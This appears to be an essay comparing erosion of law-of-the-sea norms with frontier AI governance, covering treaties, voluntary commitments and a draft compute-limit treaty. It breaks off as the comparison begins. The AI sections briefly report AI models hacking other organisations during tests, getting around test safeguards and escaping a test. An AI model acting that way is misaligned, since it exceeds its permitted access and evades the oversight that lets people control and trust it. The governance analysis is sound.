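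Article 137 of the treaty forbids parties to recognise rights to minerals taken outside the rules of Part XI. If a party state enforces the article, its smelters, banks and insurers could therefore run a legal risk by handling nodules mined under an American permit.

### Seizing tankers on the high seas

The United States never accepted the rules on seabed mining, but its merchant fleet and navy have long relied on the rule that only the flag state may normally stop a ship on the high seas. Under Article 110 of UNCLOS, a warship may board a foreign merchant ship if it reasonably suspects, for example, that the ship is engaged in piracy or slave trading or has no nationality, but the article does not list breaking another country's sanctions as a ground for boarding.

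On 10 December 2025 US forces seized the tanker *Skipper* off Venezuela. An American magistrate had signed a warrant in November, based on the ship's alleged role in shipping oil for Iran's Revolutionary Guards and Hezbollah, both of which the United States lists as terrorist organisations. The ship was flying Guyana's flag, but Guyana said the ship was not on its register. On 16 December President Trump announced a blockade of sanctioned tankers sailing to or from Venezuela. Four days later US forces boarded the *Centuries*, which flew Panama's flag and was not on the American sanctions list. The White House said the ship was falsely flagged and carrying sanctioned oil.

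Another tanker, the *Bella 1*, refused to stop and fled across the Atlantic. Its crew painted a Russian flag on the hull, and Russia registered the ship under the name *Marinera*. US forces seized it in the North Atlantic on 7 January 2026, again with a warrant. In February they boarded the *Aquila II* in the Indian Ocean after following it from the Caribbean.

Washington's best argument is that a ship without a valid flag has no state whose rights a boarding could violate. American courts have held since the 1980s that any country may apply its law to such a ship. Britain's Privy Council reasoned similarly in 1948, when it upheld the seizure of a ship carrying Jewish migrants to Palestine. However, UNCLOS allows a warship to board a stateless ship but does not mention confiscating it, and some lawyers think confiscation requires a further link to the confiscating state. The boarding of the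 *Skipper* was therefore easy to defend, but the right to keep the ship and its oil is less certain. The argument does not cover a validly registered ship unless the flag state consents.

The *Marinera* is the hardest case. The White House considered it stateless because it had been flying a false flag when the chase began. Russia's transport ministry answered that no state may use force against ships duly registered in another country. Article 92 bars a ship from changing its flag during a voyage except in the case of a real transfer of ownership or change of registry, so Russia had a serious argument. The United States could not rely on the right of hot pursuit, which applies only to a chase that begins in or near the pursuing state's own waters, over a breach of its laws there.

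The law of naval warfare gives states at war wider powers, including the right to search neutral merchant ships for contraband and capture those that run a blockade. The United States can invoke these powers for its blockade of Iranian ports, whether or not the war itself is lawful. Its case for the first Venezuelan seizures is much weaker. In 2025 the administration claimed to be in an armed conflict with drug cartels, but a conflict with private groups does not normally give a state rights over neutral shipping. A lawful blockade must also apply equally to the ships of all countries, and the blockade of Venezuela covered only tankers under US sanctions.

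In *Maritime Order in the Global Era*, Köchler (2026) condemns "state piracy in the Caribbean" and great-power vigilantism on the high seas. "Piracy" is legally the wrong term, because UNCLOS reserves it for acts committed for private ends. De Lucia argues more carefully that the American campaign against other countries' excessive maritime claims loses credibility with every interception based on unilateral sanctions.

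### Have other states changed what they do?

De Lucia counts the interceptions, the mining order, China's island-building and Russia's comments as parts of one "quiet renegotiation" of the rules at sea. Much of his evidence for how governments have reacted to the United States consists of statements. After the seizures, Russia's foreign minister called for new rules, suggesting that states "sit down and agree on how to behave on the high seas", but Russia's permit system in the Arctic predates the seizures by years. China has used the mining order to present itself as the Authority's defender. Global Times' *ISA moves to challenge US, curb mining race* accuses Washington of placing domestic law above international law. China increased its patrols at Scarborough Shoal in 2025, but mostly before the first tanker seizure, and the local dispute explains the increase well enough.

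Companies have changed their behaviour on seabed mining, but governments have not. At least seven companies have applied to NOAA since April 2025, and none has yet asked the Authority for permission to mine commercially. But Alberts and Alegría know of no other country that accepts such applications on its own authority. The number of states calling for a pause in mining reached 46 in July 2026, with Mauritius, Mozambique and Congo among the latest to join. These states give mainly environmental reasons, so they are not simply reacting to the United States, but they are asking for the opposite of what it is doing.

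Some conduct on the high seas did change. In January 2026 the French navy boarded the *Grinch*, a tanker that had sailed from Russia, in the western Mediterranean. The American example may have encouraged France, but it cannot have started the practice, because France had boarded another tanker linked to Russia, the *Boracay*, in September 2025, more than two months before the Americans seized the *Skipper*. In both cases France cited doubts about the ship's flag, a ground that UNCLOS recognises. Several tankers that carry sanctioned oil also moved to the Russian register in the winter of 2025–26. Their owners evidently believed a genuine flag would still protect them, which suggests that the flag-state rule had kept some of its practical effect.

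An earlier case provides the clearest evidence that an American seizure changed another state's conduct. In 2023 the United States confiscated Iranian oil from a Greek-owned tanker, the *Suez Rajan*. In January 2024 Iran seized the same ship, by then called the *St Nikolas*, in the Gulf of Oman and described this as retaliation. Iran cited an order from an Iranian court, much as the United States cites American warrants, and did not claim that the law of the sea had changed.

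## When changed practice became the rule and when it did not

Some states have departed from accepted rules at sea, and their conduct has later become law. In 1945 the United States claimed the resources of the seabed off its coasts, and within 13 years a treaty gave every coastal state the same right. Between 1958 and 1976 Iceland extended its fishing limits in three stages to 200 miles, and other countries soon adopted that distance. China's claim to the fish and oil inside the nine-dash line has not become law. In each case one government acted first, so it was hard to tell at the outset whether it was breaching a rule, eroding it or creating a new one.

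### Signs that a rule is eroding

How a government defends its conduct is one clue to whether changed practice will become the rule. In *Things We Lost in the Fire*, Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013) distinguish two kinds of dispute about norms, or shared standards of appropriate behaviour. A dispute over application concerns whether a norm covers a particular situation and what it requires there, while a dispute over validity concerns whether the norm should bind anyone at all. Disputes over application usually make a norm more specific, they argue, while disputes over validity tend to weaken it over time. One of their examples is the responsibility to protect, under which other states should act when a government fails to protect its people from mass atrocities. Governments argued mainly about when it applies. Opponents of the ban on commercial whaling, their other example, came to reject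 the ban itself. Japan left the International Whaling Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial hunting.

On this account, a breach does not necessarily weaken a norm. A government that claims an exception concedes that the norm exists, and governments that condemn the breach reaffirm the norm. The norm erodes when breaches become widespread and states stop describing them as breaches.

Later work qualifies the distinction. *International Norm Disputes* (Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues, 2023) finds that norms stay robust under disputes over application only if these do not become permanent. *Contestation from within* (Lesch, Zimmermann and Deitelhoff, 2024) adds that a government can use such disputes to hollow out a norm gradually. Both points bear on China, which calls the 2016 award invalid but also accuses the Philippines of violating UNCLOS, for example with its law on maritime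 zones (*Selective application*, 2026). China is therefore disputing how the treaty applies, which looks less dangerous than rejecting the treaty, but it has disputed the award for ten years and shows no sign of stopping.

Whether other states copy the conduct matters as much as what the violator says. Lesch and colleagues compare American challenges to the ban on torture in the early 2000s with African opposition to the International Criminal Court, which grew after the court issued an arrest warrant for Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, in 2009. Only the African arguments spread. Lesch and colleagues attribute the difference to institutions, since the court and the UN Security Council did not respond to African complaints, while the UN's torture committee left more room for argument. Two cases cannot establish that cause, but they show that a more powerful challenger does not necessarily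 attract more imitators.

Simmons and Jo (2019), in *Measuring Norms and Normative Contestation*, propose judging a norm's strength by the beliefs, rhetoric and actions of non-state actors as well as states. At sea, non-state actors include shipowners, insurers and fishing crews, who may change their plans long before any government changes its legal position.

| Sign | Open breach | Erosion | Legal change |
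|---|---|---|---|
| The violator's justification | Denies the act or pleads an exception | Treats the conduct as routine, or denies year after year that the rule applies | Claims a right that it grants to others |
| Other governments | Object and expect compliance | Object less, or only on paper | Accept the claim and say so |
| Third states | Keep to the rule | Start to behave the same way | Copy the claim in their own laws |
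| Private actors | Keep using their rights | Plan around the loss | Plan on the new rule |

These signs can conflict, because a rule can erode in one place while holding in most of the world. Filipino crews have lost much of their access to Scarborough Shoal since 2012, but their government still objects to every closure. By Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's test, the norm has not eroded, because other states still call China's conduct a breach. Yet the fishermen's right has suffered a lasting loss of practical effect at the shoal.

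Researchers also disagree about how much power matters. Dal Mastio and Panizza (2026), in *Norms*, summarise a 2019 article in which Deitelhoff and Zimmermann find that a norm's survival depends less on the challengers' power than on the norm's institutional support and the kind of dispute. They measure robustness by whether states accept a norm in treaties and public statements, how third parties react to violations, how far states comply and whether they build the norm into their institutions. Panke and Petersohn (2016), in *Norm challenges and norm death*, use six case studies to argue that the relative strength of challengers and defenders affects the outcome. If the challengers are stronger, a vague norm in a stable setting survives in a narrower form, while a precise norm in a changing setting dies because nobody can reinterpret it to fit.

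The old 3-mile limit fits the second pattern. It was precise, and offshore drilling and long-range trawlers changed the circumstances. But Percy and Sandholtz (2022), in *Why norms rarely die*, would probably say that states replaced it. They re-examine four norms that other scholars had pronounced dead or dying, including the bans on torture and on unrestricted submarine warfare, and find that these were instead modified, replaced or made obsolete. They also warn against judging a norm by compliance alone, since norms have recovered from long periods of violation. This disagreement is partly about what "death" means, but the warning is useful for any dispute that is only ten or fifteen years old.

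### The Truman Proclamation, 1945 to 1958

On 28 September 1945 President Harry Truman proclaimed that the United States had jurisdiction and control over the natural resources of the continental shelf off its coasts. An accompanying statement put the edge of the shelf at a depth of about 100 fathoms, or 183 metres. In places that edge was more than 100 miles offshore, while the United States then recognised territorial seas of only 3 miles. But Truman left the water above the shelf open to everyone's ships and promised to settle boundaries with neighbouring states on equitable principles.

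Other governments widely copied the claim instead of objecting to it, as Chubb notes. Mexico followed a month later, Argentina in 1946 and several Gulf rulers under British protection in 1949. In 1947 Chile and Peru went further and claimed the sea as well as the seabed out to 200 miles, and the United States protested. In 1951 an arbitrator in an oil dispute in Abu Dhabi found that the doctrine of the continental shelf was not yet an established rule.

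On 29 April 1958 a UN conference in Geneva adopted the Convention on the Continental Shelf. It gave every coastal state sovereign rights over the shelf's resources to a depth of 200 metres, or deeper if the state could exploit them. What the United States had claimed for itself in the Truman Proclamation of September 1945 became a treaty right for all coastal states in 12 years and seven months. In 1969 the International Court of Justice described the proclamation as the starting point of the law on the subject and treated the convention's basic articles on the shelf as customary law.

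The claim met little resistance partly because it took almost nothing from anyone. In 1945 no company had yet drilled an offshore well out of sight of land. Truman issued a second proclamation the same day, on fishery conservation zones in the high seas next to the American coast, where foreign fleets could fish. The United States never set up a zone under it. The law on coastal fishing took much longer to change, and the process was not peaceful.

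### Iceland and the Cod Wars, 1958 to 1976

Fish made up most of Iceland's exports, and British trawlers had fished the surrounding waters for generations. Iceland moved its fishing limit from 3 to 4 miles in 1952. It then extended the limit three more times, and each time this led to a confrontation with Britain.

| New limit | In force from | What happened at sea | How the dispute ended |
|---|---|---|---|
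| 12 miles | 1 September 1958 | British warships protected trawlers fishing inside the limit | In March 1961 Britain dropped its objection and kept access to parts of the outer 6 miles for three years |
| 50 miles | 1 September 1972 | Icelandic patrol boats cut trawl wires, and British warships returned in May 1973 | In November 1973 the two governments agreed on a British catch of about 130,000 tons a year for two years |
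| 200 miles | 15 October 1975 | Patrol boats and frigates repeatedly collided, and Iceland broke off diplomatic relations in February 1976 | In June 1976 Britain accepted an average of 24 trawlers a day for six months, and after that no right to fish |

Britain had the better legal case for most of this period. In July 1974 the International Court of Justice ruled by 10 votes to 4 that Iceland could not enforce its 50-mile limit against Britain, and told both countries to negotiate a fair division of the fish. Iceland, which had refused to take part in the case, extended its limit to 200 miles less than 15 months later.

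Iceland had no navy and only a handful of patrol boats, so it could not have won a real fight. But it hosted an American base at Keflavík that NATO needed to track Soviet submarines, and its threat to close the base helps to explain why British trawlers left. The threat does not explain why the limit became law, since a concession made to save the base would have bound only Britain.

Iceland's limits became law because other coastal states wanted the same thing. In April 1960 a UN conference came within one vote of adopting a joint US-Canadian proposal for a 6-mile territorial sea plus a 6-mile fishing zone, so Iceland's 12-mile limit was already close to what most governments would accept. Britain adopted a 12-mile fishing limit in 1964. The conference that drafted UNCLOS opened in 1973 and accepted the basic idea of an EEZ early on, according to *The Exclusive Economic Zone in the United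 Nations Convention*. In April 1976, during the third Cod War, the United States passed a law creating its own 200-mile fishing zone. Britain did the same from 1 January 1977, seven months after it had given way to Iceland.

At the Vienna conference in 1968, Uruguay complained that practice which changes a treaty must begin as a breach. Iceland's case fits that description well, although the rule at stake was mostly customary. For years Iceland acted unlawfully, at least towards Britain, until the law changed to allow what it was doing. The case also complicates Panke and Petersohn's argument about power, because Iceland was far weaker than Britain, but the coalition of states that wanted wide coastal zones was stronger than the shrinking group that opposed them.

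### The 2016 award after ten years

Third states have no duty to endorse the 2016 award, so their reactions show how far its reading of UNCLOS has spread. In late 2023 AMTI's tracker listed 26 governments that had publicly called on the parties to respect the award. Another 17 had welcomed or noted it without calling for compliance, and eight had rejected it, including China, Russia and Taiwan, which occupies Itu Aba. About three quarters of the world's governments had taken no clear position. Before the ruling, China had said that more than 60 countries supported its stance, far more than the eight that rejected the award. Support for the award was also limited, and many of the 26 supporters are allies or close partners of the United States.

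Some neighbours have brought their own claims into line with the award. Trang and Duy, writing in Fulcrum, find the clearest change in the Philippines' position. It had protested against Malaysian and Vietnamese continental shelf claims because they overlapped with areas it considered its own, which implied that some Spratly features could have a shelf. In a note of 6 March 2020, it objected only that the claims covered features over which it has sovereignty. Malaysia in 2019 and Vietnam in 2024 filed further claims that appear to give the Paracels no continental shelf, although Vietnam says it owns those islands. Indonesia, which has no claim to the islands, cited the award directly in a note to the United Nations in May 2020.

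The award probably did not cause all of this. Malaysia and Vietnam had already filed a joint claim in 2009 that gave the Spratlys no continental shelf, and the Philippines had argued for the same reading since bringing its case in 2013. The two later positions are also inferred partly from what the documents leave out. Still, a government that expected the award to lose influence would have had little reason to give up a possible claim to more seabed.

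Access at sea has improved much less. In October 2016, after President Rodrigo Duterte visited Beijing, China let Filipino boats return to the waters around Scarborough Shoal. Crews who fish there today still do so because China tolerates it, although they have a right to under the award.

Survey and drilling projects have had mixed results. The tribunal found that China had acted unlawfully in 2011 when its patrol ships drove off a survey vessel at Reed Bank, in the Philippine EEZ. In 2022 the Philippine government told the company licensed for that area to suspend its work. Vietnam ordered the Spanish firm Repsol to stop drilling in 2017 and again in 2018, reportedly under Chinese pressure. But Malaysia has kept developing gas near Luconia Shoals despite constant Chinese patrols, and its large Kasawari field started production in 2024. Malaysia also avoids public quarrels with Beijing,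 so its success is weak evidence about whether citing the award helps.

*10 Years On* (Connaroe 2026), a US officer's assessment, finds that China has escalated its coercion of the Philippines since the award. An article in Fulcrum responds to such criticism by arguing that visible conduct is the wrong measure, because legal positions carry more weight in the long term. That may be right about the law, but fishermen from Masinloc have had to wait a decade for the benefit. The evidence so far indicates that China has not turned its claim into a rule that others accept, and that the award has not restored much of what the claim took away.

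### What the statistics show

Studies of many disputes can show whether these cases are typical. *Ruling the Sea*, by Nemeth, Mitchell and colleagues, analysed diplomatic disputes over maritime claims in the Western Hemisphere and Europe between 1900 and 2001. It found that declared EEZs help states reach agreement in bilateral negotiations, and that membership in UNCLOS prevents new claims and encourages the use of outside help, such as mediators and courts. Neither affects the chance that a dispute becomes militarised.

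In a 2021 study that Chubb discusses, Mitchell and Owsiak used data on the same regions to examine whether courts influence disputes that never reach them. The data followed pairs of states year by year, with about 126,000 observations in all, including 143 maritime claims. States that had declared under Article 287 of UNCLOS which court they would accept had fewer maritime claims, negotiated more peacefully and needed courts less than states that had made no declaration. Mitchell and Owsiak think a declaration makes the threat of a lawsuit more believable and the likely ruling easier to predict. Alternatively, governments that already get on with their neighbours may be more willing to name a court.

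Chubb points out, however, that this research also found no decline in conflict over maritime claims after 1982, and that disputes between UNCLOS signatories were slightly more likely than others to become militarised. These results can fit with the finding that membership prevents new claims. There were more independent states after 1982, with much wider zones that could overlap, so the total amount of conflict could hold steady even if the treaty made each pair of neighbours less likely to quarrel. The difference in militarisation may also be too small to mean much, given that Nemeth and colleagues found no effect either way.

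These findings don't show what happens in the South China Sea or the Strait of Hormuz, which are outside the two regions studied. The studies also count disputes between governments, and a rule can lose its practical effect without one. For example, if fishermen stay at home and their government says nothing, the dataset records no dispute.

### What separates the cases

The American and Icelandic claims differed from China's in that other coastal states could claim the same right for themselves. A government that disliked Iceland's 200-mile limit could at least claim 200 miles of its own. China's historic rights offer nothing comparable to Vietnam or the Philippines, because they would give China resources in its neighbours' zones.

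| Case | Who could use the same right | Who bore the cost | How united the objectors were | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental shelf | Every coastal state | Almost nobody at first | Hardly any objected | Law by 1958 |
| Iceland's fishing limits | Every coastal state | Foreign trawler fleets, mainly British and West German | Divided, since most also wanted wider zones | Law within about a decade of the last dispute |
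| China's historic rights | In practice only China | Neighbouring coastal states | Agreed on the law, divided on how far to resist | Not law, but effective control in some places |
| Iran's charges for passage | States beside straits | Shipping from every region | Mostly agreed on the law, divided on whether to pay | Unsettled |

The states that objected to Iceland's wider fishing limits did not stay united, partly because they also stood to gain from such limits. Trawler crews in Hull and Grimsby lost their best fishing grounds, but Britain, like nearly every other country with a distant-water fleet, could claim wider limits off its own coast. The Philippines has no comparable gain to offset the loss of Scarborough Shoal.

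These conditions concern only whether a claim becomes law. A state can gain physical control without meeting any of them, as China has at the shoal, if its ships outnumber everyone else's and the objectors will not risk a fight.

### Are the conditions fitted after the fact?

Anyone who already knows how a few disputes turned out can find three conditions that separate them. The conditions also overlap, because few states will unite against a right that every state can use, so the table contains less independent evidence than it seems to. Whether a claim meets the conditions also depends on how it is described. China could say that any state with a long enough history at sea may assert historic rights, which would make its claim look as open to others as Iceland's.

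One remedy is to test the conditions on claims that were not used to choose them. In the 1960s and 1970s several Latin American and African states claimed full sovereignty over a territorial sea of 200 miles, as Brazil did in 1970. The claim failed even though every coastal state could have made it. It would have restricted the American and Soviet navies across much of the world, and the two rivals opposed it together. UNCLOS set the limit at 12 miles, and Brazil reduced its claim to match in 1993. A claim that other states could also make can therefore still fail if it restricts powerful states that stay united against it.

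Canada's experience in the Arctic suggests that such a right is not strictly necessary either. In 1970 Canada passed a law to control pollution from ships up to 100 miles off its Arctic coast, and it barred the International Court of Justice from hearing disputes about the law. The United States protested. Few other countries have ice-covered coasts, so hardly any could use the same power. But Canada negotiated with the United States and the Soviet Union, and the result became Article 234 of UNCLOS. Warships were exempt, so the main objector gave up little.

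In these two further cases, how much the states that can resist stand to lose and whether they stay united predict the outcome better than whether the right is open to all. Power alone is a worse predictor, since Iceland succeeded despite being weak and China has not despite being strong. Five cases with a known result are very few, and famous disputes are not a random sample and so probably omit quiet changes that nobody resisted.

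The conditions can at least be tested at Hormuz. Compulsory charges there would fall on nearly every trading nation, including several with large navies, and only a few states could levy similar ones. The conditions therefore imply that the charges will not become law, even if some shipowners keep paying. This explanation will have failed if other states beside straits begin to charge and the governments whose ships use those straits sign treaties accepting the rates.

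## What has been agreed on frontier AI

No treaty in force limits the training of frontier AI models, so a state that wants to train a larger model than its rivals has no rule like transit passage to weaken. Europe has one binding law on such models, and a human rights convention also exists but does not cover most research. Everything else is voluntary, and much of it dates from the autumn of 2026.

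| Instrument | Date | Who accepted it | Legally binding | Who judges compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul company commitments | May 2024 | 16 companies at first | No | Each company |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Open for signature since September 2024 | European and other states, and the EU | On those that ratify it, once five have | National bodies and a conference of the parties |
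| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Since August 2025 for new models | Covers any company that offers such models in the EU | Yes | European Commission, subject to the EU's courts |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | September 2026 | Leaders from 21 countries and the European Commission | No | Nobody |
| US company accord | September 2026 | Six companies | No | The companies and an outside auditor |
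| US-China incident channel | September 2026 | Both governments | No | The two governments |
| Paris Call | November 2026 | Six to nine governments, nine or ten companies | No | National authorities, under their own standards |

### Two instruments with legal force

The EU AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in all 27 member states, and it also covers foreign companies that sell there. It uses a compute threshold, a limit or trigger based on the amount of computation used to train a model. If training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (FLOP), the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". The company must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds, secure the model against attackers and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever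 is higher. The threshold only triggers these duties, so a company that fulfils them may train a model of any size.

The AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, is a treaty that requires its parties to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States, Britain and the EU signed it on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature, but a signature alone does not bind a state to its rules. Article 3 exempts research on systems that are not yet in use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, and lets parties leave out activities that protect national security. A government may also take "other appropriate measures" for private companies instead of applying the convention's own obligations to them. Most frontier training happens in private companies before anyone uses the model,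 so the convention hardly applies to it.

### What companies and governments have promised

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to assess their frontier models and to set thresholds at which risks become "intolerable". The Logic's *AI safety institutes form network* reports that they also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not mitigate those risks. Read literally, this is the strongest promise frontier developers have made together. But each company sets its own thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate".

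The American accord of September 2026 followed admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that their models had hacked other organisations during tests. According to CNA's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?*, the accord has fewer than 400 words and four substantive points, including internal controls on cyber, biological and chemical risks and an independent auditor or evaluator. The heads of Nvidia, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it provides no penalty for a company that ignores it. xAI's Elon Musk said the executives had in effect agreed to grade each other's homework.

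Finland and Norway launched a more demanding text on 21 September. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) cites recent cases of AI systems getting around the safeguards in their tests. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leaders asked for mandatory testing before release. They also asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times) notes that the call neither creates that body nor specifies the thresholds.

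Seven weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call. Its signers promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, a public repository of non-sensitive test results, and safe channels for whistleblowers. Developers promised to disclose known risks and build mechanisms to shut down models under their control, even during training. The declaration is voluntary. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, the law professor Florian Martin-Bariteau agrees with its contents but expects it to fail without regulators to follow up.

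Sources differ even on who signed the Paris declaration. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI, one of the ten companies. The additional governments may have signed later, since the declaration remains open to new endorsements, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The United States, China, Google and Meta are on neither list, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions.

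Canada, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands signed both the September call and the later Paris Call, which is weaker on testing. The September call urged mandatory tests, whereas the Paris Call asks developers to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". In exchange, the Paris Call gained the support of the companies themselves and several governments that had not signed in September.

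The companies' signatures matter because companies build almost all of these models. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, reports that by 2022 industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant models that a Stanford index tracked. Unlike shipowners under UNCLOS, the companies are parties to the Seoul commitments, so their conduct is the only practice under those commitments.

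Few governments have had much say so far. Chesterman cites a UN advisory body's 2024 finding that the G7 members belonged to all the main international AI governance efforts it examined, while more than 100 states belonged to none. The UN General Assembly tried to correct this in August 2025 by creating a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue open to all member states. The panel published its first thematic brief in September 2026, but its job is to assess evidence, not to tell states or companies what to do. Secretary-General António Guterres has welcomed the idea of a new institution with verification powers, but member states would still have to negotiate it.

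### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, whose companies lead the field, have agreed on less than the signers of the Paris Call. At their Washington summit in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to open a channel for reporting incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, because Trump dislikes the word "artificial". Researchers normally use that term for AI far beyond human ability, so a government that did not want to report an accident with a current model could say that no superintelligence was involved.

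Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and that "no major military operation" should start without a person involved. He added that this would not affect their competition for AI supremacy. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it. The understanding concerns how armed forces use AI, so it does not restrict what either country's companies may train.

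### Wording that signers can stretch

| Wording | Where it appears | A reading that would suit a reluctant signer |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Paris Call | Our own tests found little risk, so outsiders need not look |
| "Serious cyber and AI control incidents" | Paris Call | The model escaped its test, but we caught it before it did any harm |
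| Risks that become "intolerable" | Seoul commitments | We have studied the risk further and can now tolerate it |
| Models must not hack other systems "in unintended ways" | US accord | Our staff intended this attack |
| "Major military operation" | US-China understanding, as Bessent described it | This was one of many small strikes |

The first phrase is partly circular, because a company may need outsiders to find out how large the risk is. The same sentence of the Paris Call adds "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that has never let outsiders test its models before release could cite that record as its existing practice.

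The verbs also differ in strength. Developers "commit" to disclosing risks and to shutdown mechanisms, but they only "acknowledge" the danger that users will remove safeguards from downloadable models. All the signers "recognize the value" of better incident reporting and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, so a signer that reported no incidents for a year could still claim to have complied.

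The EU AI Act is more precise. It defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or the environment, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. This leaves less room for argument but does not cover near misses well. The Paris Call is broader on this point and mentions "precursor signals" of serious harm, but it creates no duty to report them.

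Companies still set their own risk thresholds under binding law. They can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a code of practice published in July 2025, which asks each company to define the level of systemic risk it will accept and to justify its choice. Unlike the Seoul commitments, the Act lets the Commission reject that justification.

Some of this vagueness is sensible, because nobody knows exactly which test result should stop a release, and a fixed list of tests would soon be out of date. But unlike UNCLOS, the voluntary AI texts have no court to settle what vague terms mean, so a self-serving reading can stand indefinitely unless other signers or the public object.

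### Changing the text in the open

The EU has already weakened part of its AI law by formal amendment. The Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and a year later for AI built into regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the first deadline. The Commission had to propose the delay publicly, and the European Parliament and the member states had to approve it, so opponents could see what they were losing and for how long. The Commission could instead have left the dates alone and quietly declined to enforce the rules, which would have been harder to contest.

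Anthropic also changed its text openly, but it did not need anyone else's consent. Since 2023 its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 Anthropic published a new version without the unilateral commitments to pause. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the world could become less safe.

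The Seoul commitments did not change, and Anthropic is still a signer. They still commit each company not to develop a model whose risks it cannot keep below its thresholds. Whether Anthropic's new policy is compatible with that commitment depends on which risks Anthropic calls intolerable, and the Seoul text leaves that decision to Anthropic. A company can thus reduce what a shared commitment requires of it by openly rewriting its own policy.

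### Practice that moved while the wording stayed

Two episodes from the spring of 2025 come closer to quiet change. The Seoul signers had promised to be transparent about how they assess their frontier models, and companies usually do this in a report published with each release. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without one, saying the release was "experimental", and published a short report about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was honouring them. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model.

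Both companies changed how they described what they were doing, as China did with its platform at Scarborough Shoal. OpenAI had the stronger argument, because the commitments cover only frontier models and it already offered more capable ones. Google was giving the public its most capable model, so calling it "experimental" mainly gave the company more time.

The signers had agreed to publish their safety frameworks by a summit in Paris in February 2025. xAI had only a draft by then. It promised a final version within three months but did not publish it until August.

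None of these episodes yet amounts to erosion. Google and xAI eventually published, and outsiders noticed each lapse quickly. The commitments are too recent to distinguish a few late reports from a trend. But the Seoul text provided no body to hear critics' complaints, and Google could deny the breach without defending its interpretation before a judge.

### A draft treaty that would limit training

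*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the most detailed proposal for a binding limit and includes the full text of an example agreement. The institute considers it likely that AI much smarter than humans would cause human extinction, and readers who think that risk is small will find the proposal excessive.

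The agreement would divide training runs by the total computation they use.

| Computation used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Free |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |

The ban would start at a tenth of the computation that triggers the EU's duties. By the paper's estimates, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the limit, and training OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss-120B took about five times. The proposal would therefore ban new models on the scale of some already public in 2025, although people could keep using existing ones.

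The United States and China would lead the coalition and would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could later admit others. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and the checks on compliance, and both countries could also verify compliance independently. Scher and colleagues want changes to the agreement to need approval from only a few states, so that the council can adjust it quickly.

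Verification would rely mainly on monitoring chips, because frontier training needs thousands of specialised ones. The coalition would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory and send inspectors to the data centres that use them. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about 500,000 dollars in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. If each chip performs about 10^15 operations a second in practice, 16 of them would need roughly two years to reach the banned level, but only about a week to reach the level that requires approval. The rule would therefore hinder the largest secret runs much more than medium-sized ones.

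Under the proposal, the coalition would respond to states that refused to join or broke the rules with export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, then with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, it would disrupt a project that was heading towards superintelligence. The paper argues that enforcement has to reach everyone because a pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

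Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. They also expect better algorithms to produce more capable models from the same amount of computation, so a limit of 10^24 FLOP would permit increasingly dangerous models even if every party obeyed it. The agreement would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or undermines verification, and inspectors would enforce the ban partly through interviews and whistleblowers. Governments would probably argue more over the research ban than over the compute limits, because the likely use of a research project often cannot be determined as definitely as a count of operations.

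## Would AI agreements erode in the same way?

Nobody can yet watch a binding limit on AI training erode, because no such limit exists. The disputes at sea suggest how it might happen, in an argument with five premises:

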